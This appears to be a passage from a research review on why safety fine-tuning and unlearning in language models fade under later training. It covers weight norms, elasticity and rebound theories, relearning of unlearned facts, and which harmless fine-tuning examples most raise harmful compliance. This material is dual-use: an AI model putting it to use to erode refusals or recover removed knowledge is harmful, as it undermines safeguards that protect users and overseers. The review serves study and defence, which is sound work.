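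Most other matrices write to the residual stream, or feed something that does, without a normalization layer in between. Doubling an MLP's output matrix doubles the MLP's contribution relative to everything else in the stream, which changes the next layer's input. Doubling the matrix that produces the token scores concentrates probability on the highest-scoring tokens. *Measuring the local shape of learning-rate transfer curves* (2026) describes the MLP's input matrix as especially sensitive to its learning rate because no normalization directly follows it.

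The ratio of learning rate to weight length matters for the whole model. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, trained the same models several times with different learning rates and weight lengths, but kept their ratio the same at every step. In 26 comparisons on models with up to a billion parameters, the loss curves typically differed by 0.0025. Changing only the random seed in one model moved the curve by 0.011 to 0.016.

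Scale invariance can't be the full explanation. When Liu and colleagues removed QK-Norm and also froze the learned multipliers in the remaining normalization layers, the average difference between the curves rose from 0.0023 to 0.018. Freezing the multipliers makes a model more scale-invariant, so it should have reduced the difference. The researchers don't know why the difference grew instead. They also studied only pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text, so it is an open question whether the ratio predicts the loss of safety in later fine-tuning.

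### The slowdown protects new behaviour too

Suppose safety fine-tuning turns a weight vector by five degrees. A longer vector is harder to turn in every direction, so later training that turned it back would be slowed as much as the safety training was. The vector's length also contains no information about where it pointed before. This is the symmetry problem again, since equal resistance in all directions cannot explain why the old behaviour returns.

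If anything, growth in weight length should favour the newer behaviour. A weight vector that starts at length 10 grows to about 11.8 after a thousand Adam steps of length 0.2, each roughly perpendicular to the vector. The next round of training at the same learning rate then turns it about 15% more slowly. Weight decay can cancel this growth, but then both rounds would just turn the vector at the same rate.

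Whether larger weights protect safety training can be tested cleanly in a safety-trained model with QK-Norm. Doubling its query and key matrices would leave every answer unchanged but halve the angle by which each Adam step turns those matrices. If the doubled copy then kept refusing for longer than the original under the same further training, the larger weights would be the reason. A developer who wanted faster learning could still cancel that protection by raising the learning rate for those matrices.

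The closest experiment on language models varied weight decay instead. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks, including giving safe answers. Models pretrained with more than the usual decay of 0.1 learned the tasks better. For one OLMo model, a decay of 0.1 gave the best predictions after pretraining, but 0.3 gave the best results on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

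Shorter weights may contribute to this, since an update of the same size changes their direction more. But Han and colleagues varied the learning rate during fine-tuning, which should compensate for a difference in weight length. They attribute the benefit to other effects of weight decay, such as making concepts easier to separate in the activations. They measured how well a model learned to be safe, but did not train it further to see how long the safety lasted. A model that adapts more easily might learn refusals better and also lose them sooner.

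*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) looks more directly for a force that acts on old abilities. The researchers fine-tuned models to stop using some of the rules they had learned. The models soon stopped using them, but classifiers could still detect the rules in the activations for much longer. The speed of this slower loss depended on the square of the learning rate, so tripling the learning rate made the loss about nine times as fast.

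Random drift would produce that pattern. After t random steps of size η, the average squared distance from the start is proportional to η²t. A steady push would instead produce a distance proportional to ηt. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning, on average, neither systematically removed nor preserved the unused rules, which degraded through noise in the updates. A stabilizer that preserved old abilities during training should have produced a steady push. The experiment used artificial rules, so it is only indirect evidence about refusals.

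### Steering written into the weights

A pull towards the old state might also act on the weights. Glass and colleagues wrote steering into the weights of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their experiment is a good test because they knew exactly what they had changed and could measure whether training reversed it.

For shorter answers, they first built a steering direction d from prompts that asked for brief answers and prompts that invited long ones. They then changed each matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

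W ← W + a · d(dᵀW)

The row vector dᵀW gives how strongly each input to the matrix contributes to its output along d. The edit multiplies the output's component along d by 1 + a and leaves the rest unchanged. With a = 0.5, for example, a component of 2 becomes 3. The researchers chose the value of a separately for each layer because using a = 1 in every layer produced broken text.

They then trained the edited models further in two ways: on a general collection of example answers, and with a reward for good answers. The table shows the average length, in tokens, of answers to 300 requests for a very brief summary.

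| Model | Original | After the edit | Then trained on example answers | Or trained with a reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82 | 53 | 53 | 55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 170 | 85 | 70 | 77 |
| Llama-3-8B | 130 | 76 | 64 | 75 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31 | 17 | 27 | 15 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 127 | 72 | 128 | 75 |

Brevity survived the reward training in all five models. It also survived training on example answers in the three Llama models, two of which became even briefer, but it mostly or completely disappeared in the other two. Qwen's answers were so short to begin with that its loss of brevity amounts to only ten tokens. On average, training on example answers removed 27% of the brevity effect and 69% of the effect of removing refusal, which some of the examples directly contradicted.

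Later training hardly changed the edit itself. Training on example answers reversed an average of 0.04% of the brevity edit, and never more than 0.1%. In the example above, the matrix would still write at least 2.999 units along d, whereas a full reversal would bring it back to 2. In each of the 20 runs, which covered both behaviours and both kinds of training, training reversed less than 2% of the edit. Across these runs, the amount reversed did not correlate significantly with how much of the behaviour returned.

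Training changed the matrices along the steering direction d about 2.9 times as much as along random directions. But the changes were nearly perpendicular to the original pattern dᵀW, with a cosine similarity of 0.07, so training mostly altered which inputs make a matrix write along d and did little to restore the old strengths.

The result suggests new pathways because SOLAR returned to its old answer length while the edited component stayed in place. Some other change must have offset that component. For instance, later layers might respond less to d, or a different direction might promote longer answers. Glass and colleagues predict that steering again along the same direction would no longer reverse the recovered behaviour, but they did not test this.

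The study lacks a control for the SOLAR result. After the same reward training, unedited models' answers averaged 96 tokens, compared with 59 for the edited models. The researchers did not make this comparison for the training on example answers, which might lengthen SOLAR's answers with or without the edit. If so, the edit might still be shortening the answers, and the return to 128 tokens would be a coincidence of two opposite effects.

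The refusal experiments included a control, in which unedited models received the same training. Afterward, the unedited models refused 94% of harmful requests and the edited models refused 61%, so some of the edit's effect remained. This was true even of SOLAR, whose edited copy returned to its original refusal rate of about 60% while its unedited copy rose to 79%.

The experiment differs from ordinary safety fine-tuning in that the researchers changed the models with a calculated edit, and the refusal edit removed safe behaviour instead of adding it. Still, if training generally pulled weights back towards their old values, it should have acted on these edits too. Training left the edits almost unchanged, even when the old behaviour came back.

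### The elasticity account

Ji and colleagues give a reason why training might favour the old behaviour without any such pull on individual weights. Their argument for what they call elasticity starts from the link between prediction and compression. If a model gives the next token a probability p, a good code can store that token in −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/8 takes three. A model that predicts a set of texts better can therefore compress them further.

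One explanation treats a language model as a compressor of limited size. The model records how often each continuation occurs in a tree of possible texts, down to a maximum depth that is greater for larger models. When it compresses several datasets at once, the frequencies it records are averages weighted by dataset size.

Now take a large dataset for pretraining, a small one for safety, and a third one that is smaller still, for later fine-tuning. As the third grows, the model compresses both of the others less well. Ji and colleagues derive that the fit to the safety data worsens faster by a factor of roughly

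k = size of pretraining data / size of safety data

If the pretraining data is 10,000 times as large as the safety data, the fit to the safety data worsens about 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data, up to a constant factor. The proof assumes that the frequencies of continuations follow a Pareto distribution, with a few very common continuations and a long tail of rare ones. Ji and colleagues consider this assumption the theory's main weakness.

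A bigger problem is that the theorem describes a model fitted to all three datasets together, whereas developers train on them one after another, and later fine-tuning no longer includes the pretraining text. If data counted only by volume, a few thousand refusals would hardly have changed a model trained on trillions of tokens. Safety fine-tuning works because recent examples have far more influence than their number suggests, and the same should be true of whatever examples come next. The theorem gives a reason to expect small datasets to be fragile, but it doesn't explain how the pretraining text still affects a later training run.

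Ji and colleagues divide elasticity into resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour, and rebound, the tendency of models that have moved further from that behaviour to return to it faster. As evidence for resistance, they found lower error when they trained saved versions of a model to behave like earlier versions than when they trained them to behave like later ones. To test rebound, they trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on a smaller number of examples of the opposite kind. Models with more of the first training scored higher before the second, but their scores then fell faster and ended lower. The decline slowed as the second training continued.

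The researchers interpret the fast fall as rebound and the later levelling as resistance near the pretrained state. But the second stage taught the opposite behaviour, so the falling score may only show that the model learned it. A pretrained model does not write negative film reviews by default, either. The lower endpoint is harder to explain this way, because it means more safety training left a model less safe after the same later training.

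Rebound also appeared stronger in larger Qwen models, across three sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more text. The TinyLlama comparison is more relevant because the theory predicts that more pretraining data makes safety training more fragile. But it covers only 2 to 3 trillion tokens, and later versions of a model also differ in other ways, such as their weight norms. The size comparison is weaker evidence of a pull towards pretraining, because larger models may just learn faster from any examples.

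### Driving and rebound terms

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) describes the same phenomenon one training step at a time. It defines an alignment score S, the probability that the model's answer counts as aligned (for example, safe). The main result splits the change in S into the effect of the new data (the driving term) and an effect of the model's current answers (the rebound term).

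The formula is easiest to follow for an answer of a single token, if we ignore similarities between tokens:

change in S ∝ S(1 − S) × (drive + rebound)

drive = Σ (aᵢ − uᵢ) pᵢ

rebound = −S Σ aᵢ² + (1 − S) Σ uᵢ²

Here aᵢ is the probability of token i among the model's aligned answers, uᵢ its probability among the unaligned ones, and pᵢ its frequency in the training data. The drive is positive when the data resembles the model's aligned answers more than its unaligned ones. The sum of squares measures how narrow a set of answers is. It equals 1 if the answers are always the same and 0.25 if four answers are equally likely.

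Suppose unaligned answers take four equally likely forms, and the new training data resembles neither kind of answer, so that the drive is zero.

| Aligned answers | S | Rebound | S(1 − S) × rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed refusal | 0.90 | −0.875 | −0.079 |
| Four equally likely refusals | 0.90 | −0.200 | −0.018 |
| One fixed refusal | 0.99 | −0.988 | −0.010 |

The score falls more than four times as fast with a single fixed refusal as with four varied ones. The last row shows that a larger rebound term doesn't always mean a faster loss of safety. The term is stronger at S = 0.99 than at 0.90, but the score falls more slowly because the factor S(1 − S) is much smaller.

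The rebound comes from how supervised fine-tuning changes token scores. Each step raises the scores of the tokens in the data and lowers the scores of the tokens the model currently produces, most of all those it produces most often. These effects cancel if the data exactly matches the model's own answers. Otherwise, the model's dominant answer becomes less likely, whatever that answer is.

The formula has no term for the pretrained model. In the simplified case, if both kinds of answer are equally narrow, the rebound pushes S towards 0.5, whether the model was safe 10% or 80% of the time before safety training. The rebound can explain why a one-sided behaviour is easy to disturb, but it does not by itself explain a return to the original level. Because the rebound comes from the training objective, it would also occur in a model without normalization, attention sinks or compensating layers.

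The full theory includes a kernel, a set of numbers that measure how much a training step on one token in one context changes the scores of tokens in another context. Through these influences, training on cooking recipes could affect refusals. Huang and colleagues assume that the relative pattern of influences stays roughly constant, which earlier work supports for short runs of supervised fine-tuning. The theory does not yet cover training with rewards, and it may not hold for industrial-scale fine-tuning.

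The predictions were tested on the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, not the instruction-tuned ones. Qwen3-8B was left out of the safety tests because its base version already includes safety training. Training on opposing examples quickly brought safe behaviour back down to its earlier level, however long the safety training had lasted. Harmful behaviour was just as unstable. Models that had learned to give misaligned answers lost most of that behaviour after a few steps of training on harmless ones.

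That symmetry is hard to explain with a stabilizer that specifically protects the pretrained state, unless both results count as a return to that state. In each case, the training data also pushed the model in the direction of the change. The more informative experiment first trained models on four sets of safe answers, ranging from one fixed template to a wide variety of styles, and then on ordinary instruction data unrelated to safety. At matched levels of safety, models trained on narrower sets lost it faster, as the theory predicts.

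Another possible explanation is that a model trained on narrow data, such as a single template, learns to produce a phrase without learning much about which requests are dangerous, and that such a shallow change is easier to overwrite. Huang and colleagues could not measure the driving and rebound terms in full-sized models, so they describe their experiments only as consistent with the theory.

They also found an effect that the elasticity account does not predict. They reversed a trained behaviour until the model's scores returned to the pretrained level, then trained it on the original examples again. The longer the first round of training had been, the faster the behaviour came back. A test of behaviour alone can therefore miss differences in how quickly two models will change. This effect may also help explain relearning after unlearning.

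### Which training examples cause the most loss

Some harmless training examples remove much more safety than others. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* ranks examples by the size of the gradient each produces in the safety-trained model. A large gradient means that fitting the example would require a large change from what the model would currently write.

The researchers fine-tuned two models on 3,000 examples chosen from 15,000 ordinary instructions. They chose either the examples with the largest gradients, those with gradients closest to the median size, or a random sample. They then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

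| Training examples | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original safety-trained model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Close to the median gradient | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Longest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

Many of the examples with large gradients required a very short answer, such as a category or a single fact, where the model would normally have written several sentences. Their content was harmless, but their format weakened the model's safety. In a longer test with four consecutive training tasks, leaving out such examples cut the average rate of harmful compliance in Qwen-2.5-7B from 36.7% to 10.2%. Training only on the examples with the smallest gradients preserved safety even better, but the models scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on the new tasks.

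*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives a general upper bound on how much earlier ability a model can lose in one training step. The bound is proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the current training loss, so at the same learning rate, an example with four times the loss has twice the bound. The paper proposes taking smaller steps while the loss is high. Larger changes to the model can disturb more of what it has learned, so this result doesn't require the model to be pulled back towards an earlier state.

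*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* argues that gradient size does not fully explain why safety degrades, but the experiment it cites is a poor test of this. Gradient clipping, which caps the length of the gradient, reduced harmful compliance in Qwen-2.5-7B only from 36.7% to 31.2%. However, the experiment used a version of Adam, which divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients and so undoes much of the cap's effect. Clipping also shortens the combined gradient of a whole batch without removing any single example's influence on its direction.

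The paper also looks for signs that these examples push the model back towards its pretrained state, as the elasticity account suggests. Training on them left the models' output probabilities closer to those of the pretrained model, and further from those of the safety-trained model, than training on the median examples did. But short, bare answers may be more typical of a pretrained model, in which case learning the format would move the probabilities closer to the pretrained model's without any restoring force.

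The most direct evidence comes from the weights that safety training changed most. The researchers took the top 1,000 in a given part of the model and measured how closely each example's update pointed back towards their pretrained values. In the last layer, updates from examples with long gradients pointed back slightly more than updates from examples with gradients of median length. The average cosine similarity was 0.119 compared with 0.104 in one set of Qwen's attention weights, and 0.104 compared with 0.102 in Llama's MLP. There was no such difference in the middle layers of either model.

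These differences are too small to explain why training on the examples with the largest gradients left harmful compliance about three times as high as training on those with median gradients. Their location doesn't fit the known stabilizers well either. Patrawala and colleagues found that corrections between neighbouring layers occur mainly in the first two thirds of a model. If these corrections were pulling later training back towards the pretrained weights, the effect would plausibly appear in the middle layers.

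## Why unlearned knowledge comes back

Unlike safety fine-tuning, which adds a behaviour to a model, unlearning aims to remove something. If a fact is gone, later training should have nothing to bring back, so researchers use relearning to measure how well unlearning worked. But a model that never knew a fact can sometimes guess it or work it out, so the measurement needs a baseline.

### The retrained reference

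In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) compare the unlearned model with one trained in the same way on the same data, minus the forget set (the data to be unlearned). They count unlearning as successful if the two models behave similarly when asked about the forget set. Benign relearning is the return of forgotten content after training on harmless data that does not include it.

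The reference model, trained without the forget set, does not always score zero on it. TOFU, a popular test of unlearning, consists of 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 fictitious authors. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found that a model trained only on the rest of TOFU answered a considerable share of the forget questions correctly, perhaps because the remaining authors resemble the missing ones. An unlearned model that answers the same questions correctly may therefore not have retained anything from the forget set.

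The reference can also improve during later training. Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, studied models of knowledge graphs, which are networks of facts such as who was born where. These facts help to predict one another, since a player at a Spanish football club probably lives in Spain. The researchers therefore give the unlearned model and the reference the same further training and compare what each one gains:

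leakage = gain of the unlearned model − gain of the reference

Suppose both models start by correctly answering 5% of the questions about a fictitious author. Training on other authors raises the unlearned model to 40% and the reference to 15%. The unlearned model gains 35 points, but the reference, which never saw the facts, gains 10, so the leakage is 25 points.

Leakage can be misleading if the two models start at different levels. If unlearning pushes a model down to 0% while the reference stands at 20%, and training then brings both to 25%, the formula gives a leakage of 20 points even though the two end up equal. *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) found such overshooting in some TOFU experiments, where two common methods, RMU and NPO, went well past the reference.

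Comparing how much an unlearned model and the reference regain can reverse the conclusion about whether unlearning worked. *UNO* (2025) made image generators forget one class of image, then trained them for 50 steps on 20 examples of that class. Every unlearned model regained less than the reference on handwritten digits, but more on celebrity faces. These were single runs, but they show that a model's output just after unlearning does not predict how it will relearn.

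*Lost but not erased* (2026) gives a clear example of a real trace of earlier learning. The researchers trained speech models on German, switched them to French, and later taught them German again. These models relearned German faster than models that had started with English, so the advantage came from the earlier German training rather than from changing languages. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the earliest layers.

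Retraining a large language model from scratch is usually too expensive, and Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), who built the unlearning benchmark BLUR, point out that researchers often lack the original training data. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) avoids these problems by teaching a model two sets of invented facts, then training a reference model in the same way but without the set that the first model has to forget. Because the first model must keep the other set, an unlearning method can't pass the test by simply restoring the model to its state before it learned either set.

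### Two ways to unlearn

Most unlearning methods fine-tune the model with a loss in two parts, one for the forget set and one for other text.

Gradient ascent handles the first part by running ordinary training in reverse. Given a sentence about a fictitious author's birthplace, it changes the weights so that the sentence becomes less probable. It has no natural stopping point and can go on until the model's text breaks down. Negative preference optimization (NPO) weakens the push as it succeeds. Let r be the text's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning. With the method's adjustable constant set to 1, NPO multiplies the gradient ascent push by

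2r / (1 + r)

This factor is 1 at the start, 0.18 when the text is a tenth as probable as before, and 0.02 when it is a hundredth as probable.

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, works on activations instead. The developer picks a layer, a random direction u of length 1, and a target length c, then trains the model to minimize

loss = average ‖h(forget text) − cu‖² + w × average ‖h(other text) − h₀(other text)‖²

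Here h is the activation at the chosen layer, h₀ is the same activation in the original model, and w sets the balance between the two terms. The first term pulls all activations on the forget text toward one meaningless point. The second keeps activations on other text where they were. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it. The trained model acts much as if a steering vector were added whenever the forgotten topic comes up. Later layers then receive almost the same activation whatever the question, so the model guesses or writes nonsense.

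The two families may be more alike than they look. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding small random noise to an activation raises the average loss on the text, assuming the loss curves upwards in every direction. Misdirecting activations would then be an indirect way of raising the loss. But the derivation requires small noise that averages to zero, while RMU moves every activation a long way in the same direction, so the equivalence is only approximate.

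### Scaling the target to the activation

The target length c is where unlearning runs into the growth of the residual stream. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, found that the forget loss fails to converge when activations are longer than c. RMU therefore works poorly in middle and late layers. Their Adaptive RMU replaces the fixed length with a multiple of the activation's own length in the original model:

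target = β‖h₀‖u

A simplified calculation suggests why this helps. Suppose each training step could move an activation directly, 1% of the way to its target, and the activation starts perpendicular to u.

| Length of the activation | Length of the target | Turn towards u in the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 (fixed) | 0.6° |
| 100 | 10 (fixed) | 0.06° |
| 100 | 100 (adaptive, β = 1) | 0.6° |

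In the second row, nearly all of the step goes into shortening the activation. This has little effect on the next block, because normalization removes the length. In layers with long activations, most of the early movement toward a fixed target is therefore wasted. Real training updates weights rather than activations, but the loss has the same imbalance.

Dang and colleagues also report what looks like a stabilizer. When they added a fixed noise vector to the average activation on forget text in Zephyr-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, its relative effect was smaller in deeper layers. They take this to mean that deeper layers are more robust to noise, but growth in the length of the activations could produce the whole pattern. Their measure divides the squared change by the squared length of the later activation, so if that length grew fourfold, the measure would fall by a factor of sixteen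 even if the noise kept its full size.

Unlearning with adaptive scaling can work in late layers. Dosajh and Sanghi (2025), in *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, applied Adaptive RMU to each run of three consecutive layers in a 16-layer OLMo model, for an unlearning competition that used synthetic personal details, invented stories and real documents. Layers 12 to 14, counting from 0, gave the best overall score, 0.554, compared with 0.284 for the first three layers. Most of that advantage came from a privacy measure, which tests whether an outsider can tell that the model was once trained on a text. Layers 5 to 7 scored higher on forgetting the right material and keeping the rest (0.637 against 0.565). Dosajh and Sanghi did not run ordinary RMU on the same layers, so the late-layer result may be due to the choice of layers rather than the adaptive scaling.

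Norm growth thus affects how well unlearning takes hold at a given depth. It gives later training no reason to bring the knowledge back.

### Hidden or removed

If unlearning has only stopped a model from showing knowledge that is still in its weights, the model can relearn it without a restoring force. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes neurons that come to suppress a fact during unlearning, though the fact remains in the model. Later training can disturb these neurons, and the fact reappears. Because the suppression was part of the intervention, its loss means that later training has undone a shallow weight change, not that a stabilizer has restored the fact.

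BLUR offers some evidence that models learn to react to a topic instead of losing facts about it. Hu and colleagues took a Llama-2 model that had unlearned Harry Potter and asked it about another fantasy series. Its answers reproduced 31% of the original model's wording. When they added a Harry Potter question before the one about the other series, the figure dropped to 14%. They don't report the same comparison for the original model, so part of the drop may only reflect the space taken by answering two questions.

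*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) looked for hidden knowledge directly by training a new final layer on the internal features of image classifiers that had unlearned some classes. The unlearned models in the table below recognised at most 6% of the forgotten images when judged by their ordinary output. The table shows how many the new final layer recognised.

| Model | CIFAR-10, one class forgotten | CIFAR-100, one class | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
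|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| Retrained reference | 77% | 85% | 30% |
| Unlearned with random labels | 92% | 79% | 58% |
| Unlearned with NegGrad+ (gradient ascent) | 67% | 67% | 55% |
| Unlearned with SCRUB | 75% | 72% | 57% |

A network that has never seen a class can still separate it from the others using features it learned elsewhere, so without the reference in the second row, every unlearned model would seem to have kept the forgotten classes. Compared with that reference, only the random-label method retained anything on CIFAR-10, none of the three methods did on CIFAR-100, and all three clearly did on Tiny-ImageNet. Hidden knowledge therefore explains some failures, but how often depends on the method and the data. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) recommends comparing an unlearned model with a range of retrained ones, because randomness in training makes each retrained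 model different.

### Training that repairs the damage

An unlearned fact can return if the model still holds it in hidden form, but this doesn't explain why training on something else should bring it back. Fazel and colleagues found a reason in their knowledge graphs.

TransE, one of the models used, stores a vector for each entity, such as a person or place, and one for each type of relation. It treats a fact as true if the first entity's vector plus the relation's vector is close to the second entity's vector. To remove the fact that Ann was born in Oslo, an unlearning method moves the vectors for Ann and Oslo. This also damages true facts that involve either of them, such as Ann's profession or Oslo's country. When users later train the model on true facts, the vectors move back, which repairs the damaged facts and also restores Ann's birthplace.

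With GraphDPO, a recent method, the forgotten facts initially ranked nearly as low as in the reference. After further training, the leakage was about equal to the amount the method had removed. Fazel and colleagues traced this leakage to the entity vectors that forgotten and remaining facts share. They designed a method that calculates how further training will repair the forgotten facts and favours changes that will survive it. Its leakage was 46% to 63% lower than that of the strongest earlier method on one graph, and 50% to 82% lower on another.

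This matters for premise 4 because the facts return even though a TransE model has no stack of layers, no attention and no later components that could compensate for a change. The repair also favours the old weights over the edited ones, which a general resistance to change would not do. The old weights fitted the remaining facts well and the edited weights do not, so training on those facts moves the model back towards its old state. The same could happen in a language model, which shares its weights among far more facts than a knowledge graph model does.

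### Topic or sentence form

Researchers disagree about which data triggers relearning in language models. Hu and colleagues tested the effect of topic overlap by training unlearned models on text that contained none of the answers, at three levels of relevance. For Harry Potter, they used a description of the character, general text about wizards and magic, and "Lorem ipsum", which is meaningless filler. For a set of famous people, they used text about films and celebrities, text about car brands, and the same filler. The scores measure how much of the original model's answer reappeared, from 0 to 1.

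| Forgotten topic and method | After unlearning | High relevance | Medium relevance | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter, gradient ascent | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Harry Potter, SCRUB | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Famous people, gradient ascent | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Famous people, NPO | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that relevance drives relearning. The Harry Potter rows support this, but the other two rows support it only weakly, because car brands restored the answers about famous people about as well as celebrity news did. The study also had no reference model retrained without the unlearned text. A model that had never read Harry Potter would probably pick up some names and phrases from a description of the character, so part of the rise to 0.49 could be new learning.

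The filler's effect on SCRUB is odd, because the filler contains nothing a model could relearn. After SCRUB, the model wrote very poor text about Harry Potter, with a perplexity of 14 compared with 1.5 for the original model. Further training of any kind may have restored some of its ability to write normally.

Yoon and colleagues found that BLUR's comparison gives larger sets more updates, because it trains on each set for a fixed number of passes. They reran it with the same number of steps for every set and recorded each set's best score at any step. Most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared, and for Harry Potter even the filler did about as well as the other sets. Taking the best score favors sets whose scores fluctuate, but BLUR's unequal training is the more serious problem.

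Their own explanation is similarity of sentence form. They measured it by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into another:

similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer sentence

Turning "cat" into "cart" takes one edit, and the longer word has four letters, so the similarity is 0.75.

The test used a Llama-2-7b-chat model that had learned all of TOFU and then unlearned ten of its authors. The target was the authors' full names, which the model had learned from questions such as "What is the full name of the author born in Kuwait City?" One relearning set covered the same topic in a different form, with other questions about the same authors. The second used questions of the same form as the target, about the full names of different authors. The average similarity to the target questions was 0.23 for the first set and 0.45 for the second.

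With all three unlearning methods, training on questions of the same form about different authors brought back more names than training on other questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, a few updates on different authors brought names back, while training on the same authors restored nothing. With SCRUB, the questions about different authors restored the forgotten names completely. This is surprising because the questions about the same authors contained the missing names. One asked where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, yet the model still did not give his name when asked for it.

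A likely reason is that unlearning on one rigid type of question damages the model's answers to every question of that type. Training on the same type of question about other authors repairs the damage, much as in the knowledge graphs. In line with this, Yoon and colleagues found that questions of the same form changed the weights in nearly the same direction as the forgotten questions would have. Under Huang and colleagues' theory of fine-tuning, topic could matter as well as form, because the effect depends only on how strongly training on one text changes the token scores for another.

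The model relearned much less when the forget set was rewritten in many different forms before unlearning. It also forgot faster and lost less of its other abilities. This counts against a stabilizer as the main cause of relearning, because the model had the same normalization layers and attention heads in both cases and only the wording of the forget set differed. However, the main experiment covers only one kind of question in a synthetic dataset, and counting character edits is a crude way to compare sentence structure.

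### Directions that change easily

Another explanation concerns which parts of an activation are changed by unlearning. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) recorded the MLP activations of Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set and ranked directions by how much the activations vary along them. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation, and thousands of minor ones account for the rest.

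Unlearning mostly changed the activations along the dominant directions. Relearning then often reversed more than 90% of the change there, and much less of it along the minor ones. Xiao and colleagues derive both patterns from a linear approximation of training. Along a direction with variance σ², the share of the change that T steps of relearning undo is roughly

1 − e^(−kσ²T)

where k is a constant. If relearning undoes 95% of the change along one direction, it undoes only about 26% along a direction with a tenth of the variance and 3% along one with a hundredth. The derivation assumes that the relearning data vary along the same dominant directions as the forget set, which is more plausible for similar data than for filler text.

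Their remedy, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. They tested it by unlearning a set of facts, retraining the model on 80% of them and asking about the other 20%. The retraining data should contain very little information about the remaining facts, so the test partly makes up for the lack of a retrained reference. On one set, the dates of twentieth-century events, the original model answered 68.4% of the questions correctly.

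| Method | After unlearning | After retraining on other dates | General knowledge (MMLU) after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 33.0% | 64.3% | 56.8% |
| RMU with MCU | 30.8% | 54.9% | 52.0% |
| RMU with CIR | 30.7% | 37.4% | 57.1% |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 31.7% | 33.7% | 57.2% |

Most of the improvement came from CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the weight updates instead of from the loss. MCU alone helped RMU somewhat on dates but hardly at all on a set of computer security questions, where accuracy after retraining fell only from 54.6% to 53.9%. Adding MCU to CIR improved results further on every set.

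The table is also evidence that repairing damage explains only part of relearning. RMU did about the same harm to general knowledge with and without CIR (the original model scored 65.1%), yet the version with CIR relearned far less. Where unlearning changes the model seems to matter, as well as how much other knowledge it damages.

In a further check, the researchers removed 32 dominant, 32 middling or 32 random directions, using a different base method that already included CIR. Accuracy on the security questions rose by 5.7 points during retraining when they removed the dominant directions, and by more than 17 points in the other two cases. That gap exaggerates the benefit because the other two models started below 20%. Guessing on these four-option questions gives 25%, so those models had overshot and had further to rise. Final accuracy was 31.6% with the dominant directions removed and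 36.9% and 37.6% in the other two cases, so the real advantage is closer to 6 points than to 12.

According to the formula, training changes dominant directions quickly, whether it moves them away from their old values or back again. The retraining data, rather than any pull towards the old state, determines which way they move. In this test, that data consists of facts from the same forget set, so training on it favours the old behaviour.

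### What representational inertia means

Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, report an effect that sounds much more like a stabilizer. When they gave a fine-tuned model the original model's activations at a middle layer, it largely returned to the original's behaviour, even though many of its own fine-tuned layers still ran afterwards. They call this representational inertia.

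They tested three unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B on multiple-choice biology questions from a benchmark for unlearning. The original model answered 65.0% correctly.

| Unlearning method | On its own | With the original's activations |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 30.6% | 63.2% |
| ELM | 24.3% | 62.5% |
| SimNPO (a simpler form of NPO) | 46.0% | 65.4% |

Scores on general knowledge stayed the same or rose slightly. This could mean that the unlearned models still held the knowledge, or that the original model had supplied it along with the activations. To find out, Sharma and Trivedi showed the original model the same questions with the answer options in a different order. The unlearned models picked the letter that was correct in the original model's version 61% to 64% of the time, and the letter correct in their own version only 11% to 13% of the time, so the answers had come from the original model.

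A separate test that did not use the original model found that some knowledge remained. A change based only on the RMU model's own activations raised its score from 31.0% to 48.9%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. For ELM, the score rose from 24.1% to 39.4%. These gains are an upper limit on how much knowledge unlearning left behind, because a model that had never seen the forget set might also answer some of the questions from general knowledge of biology.

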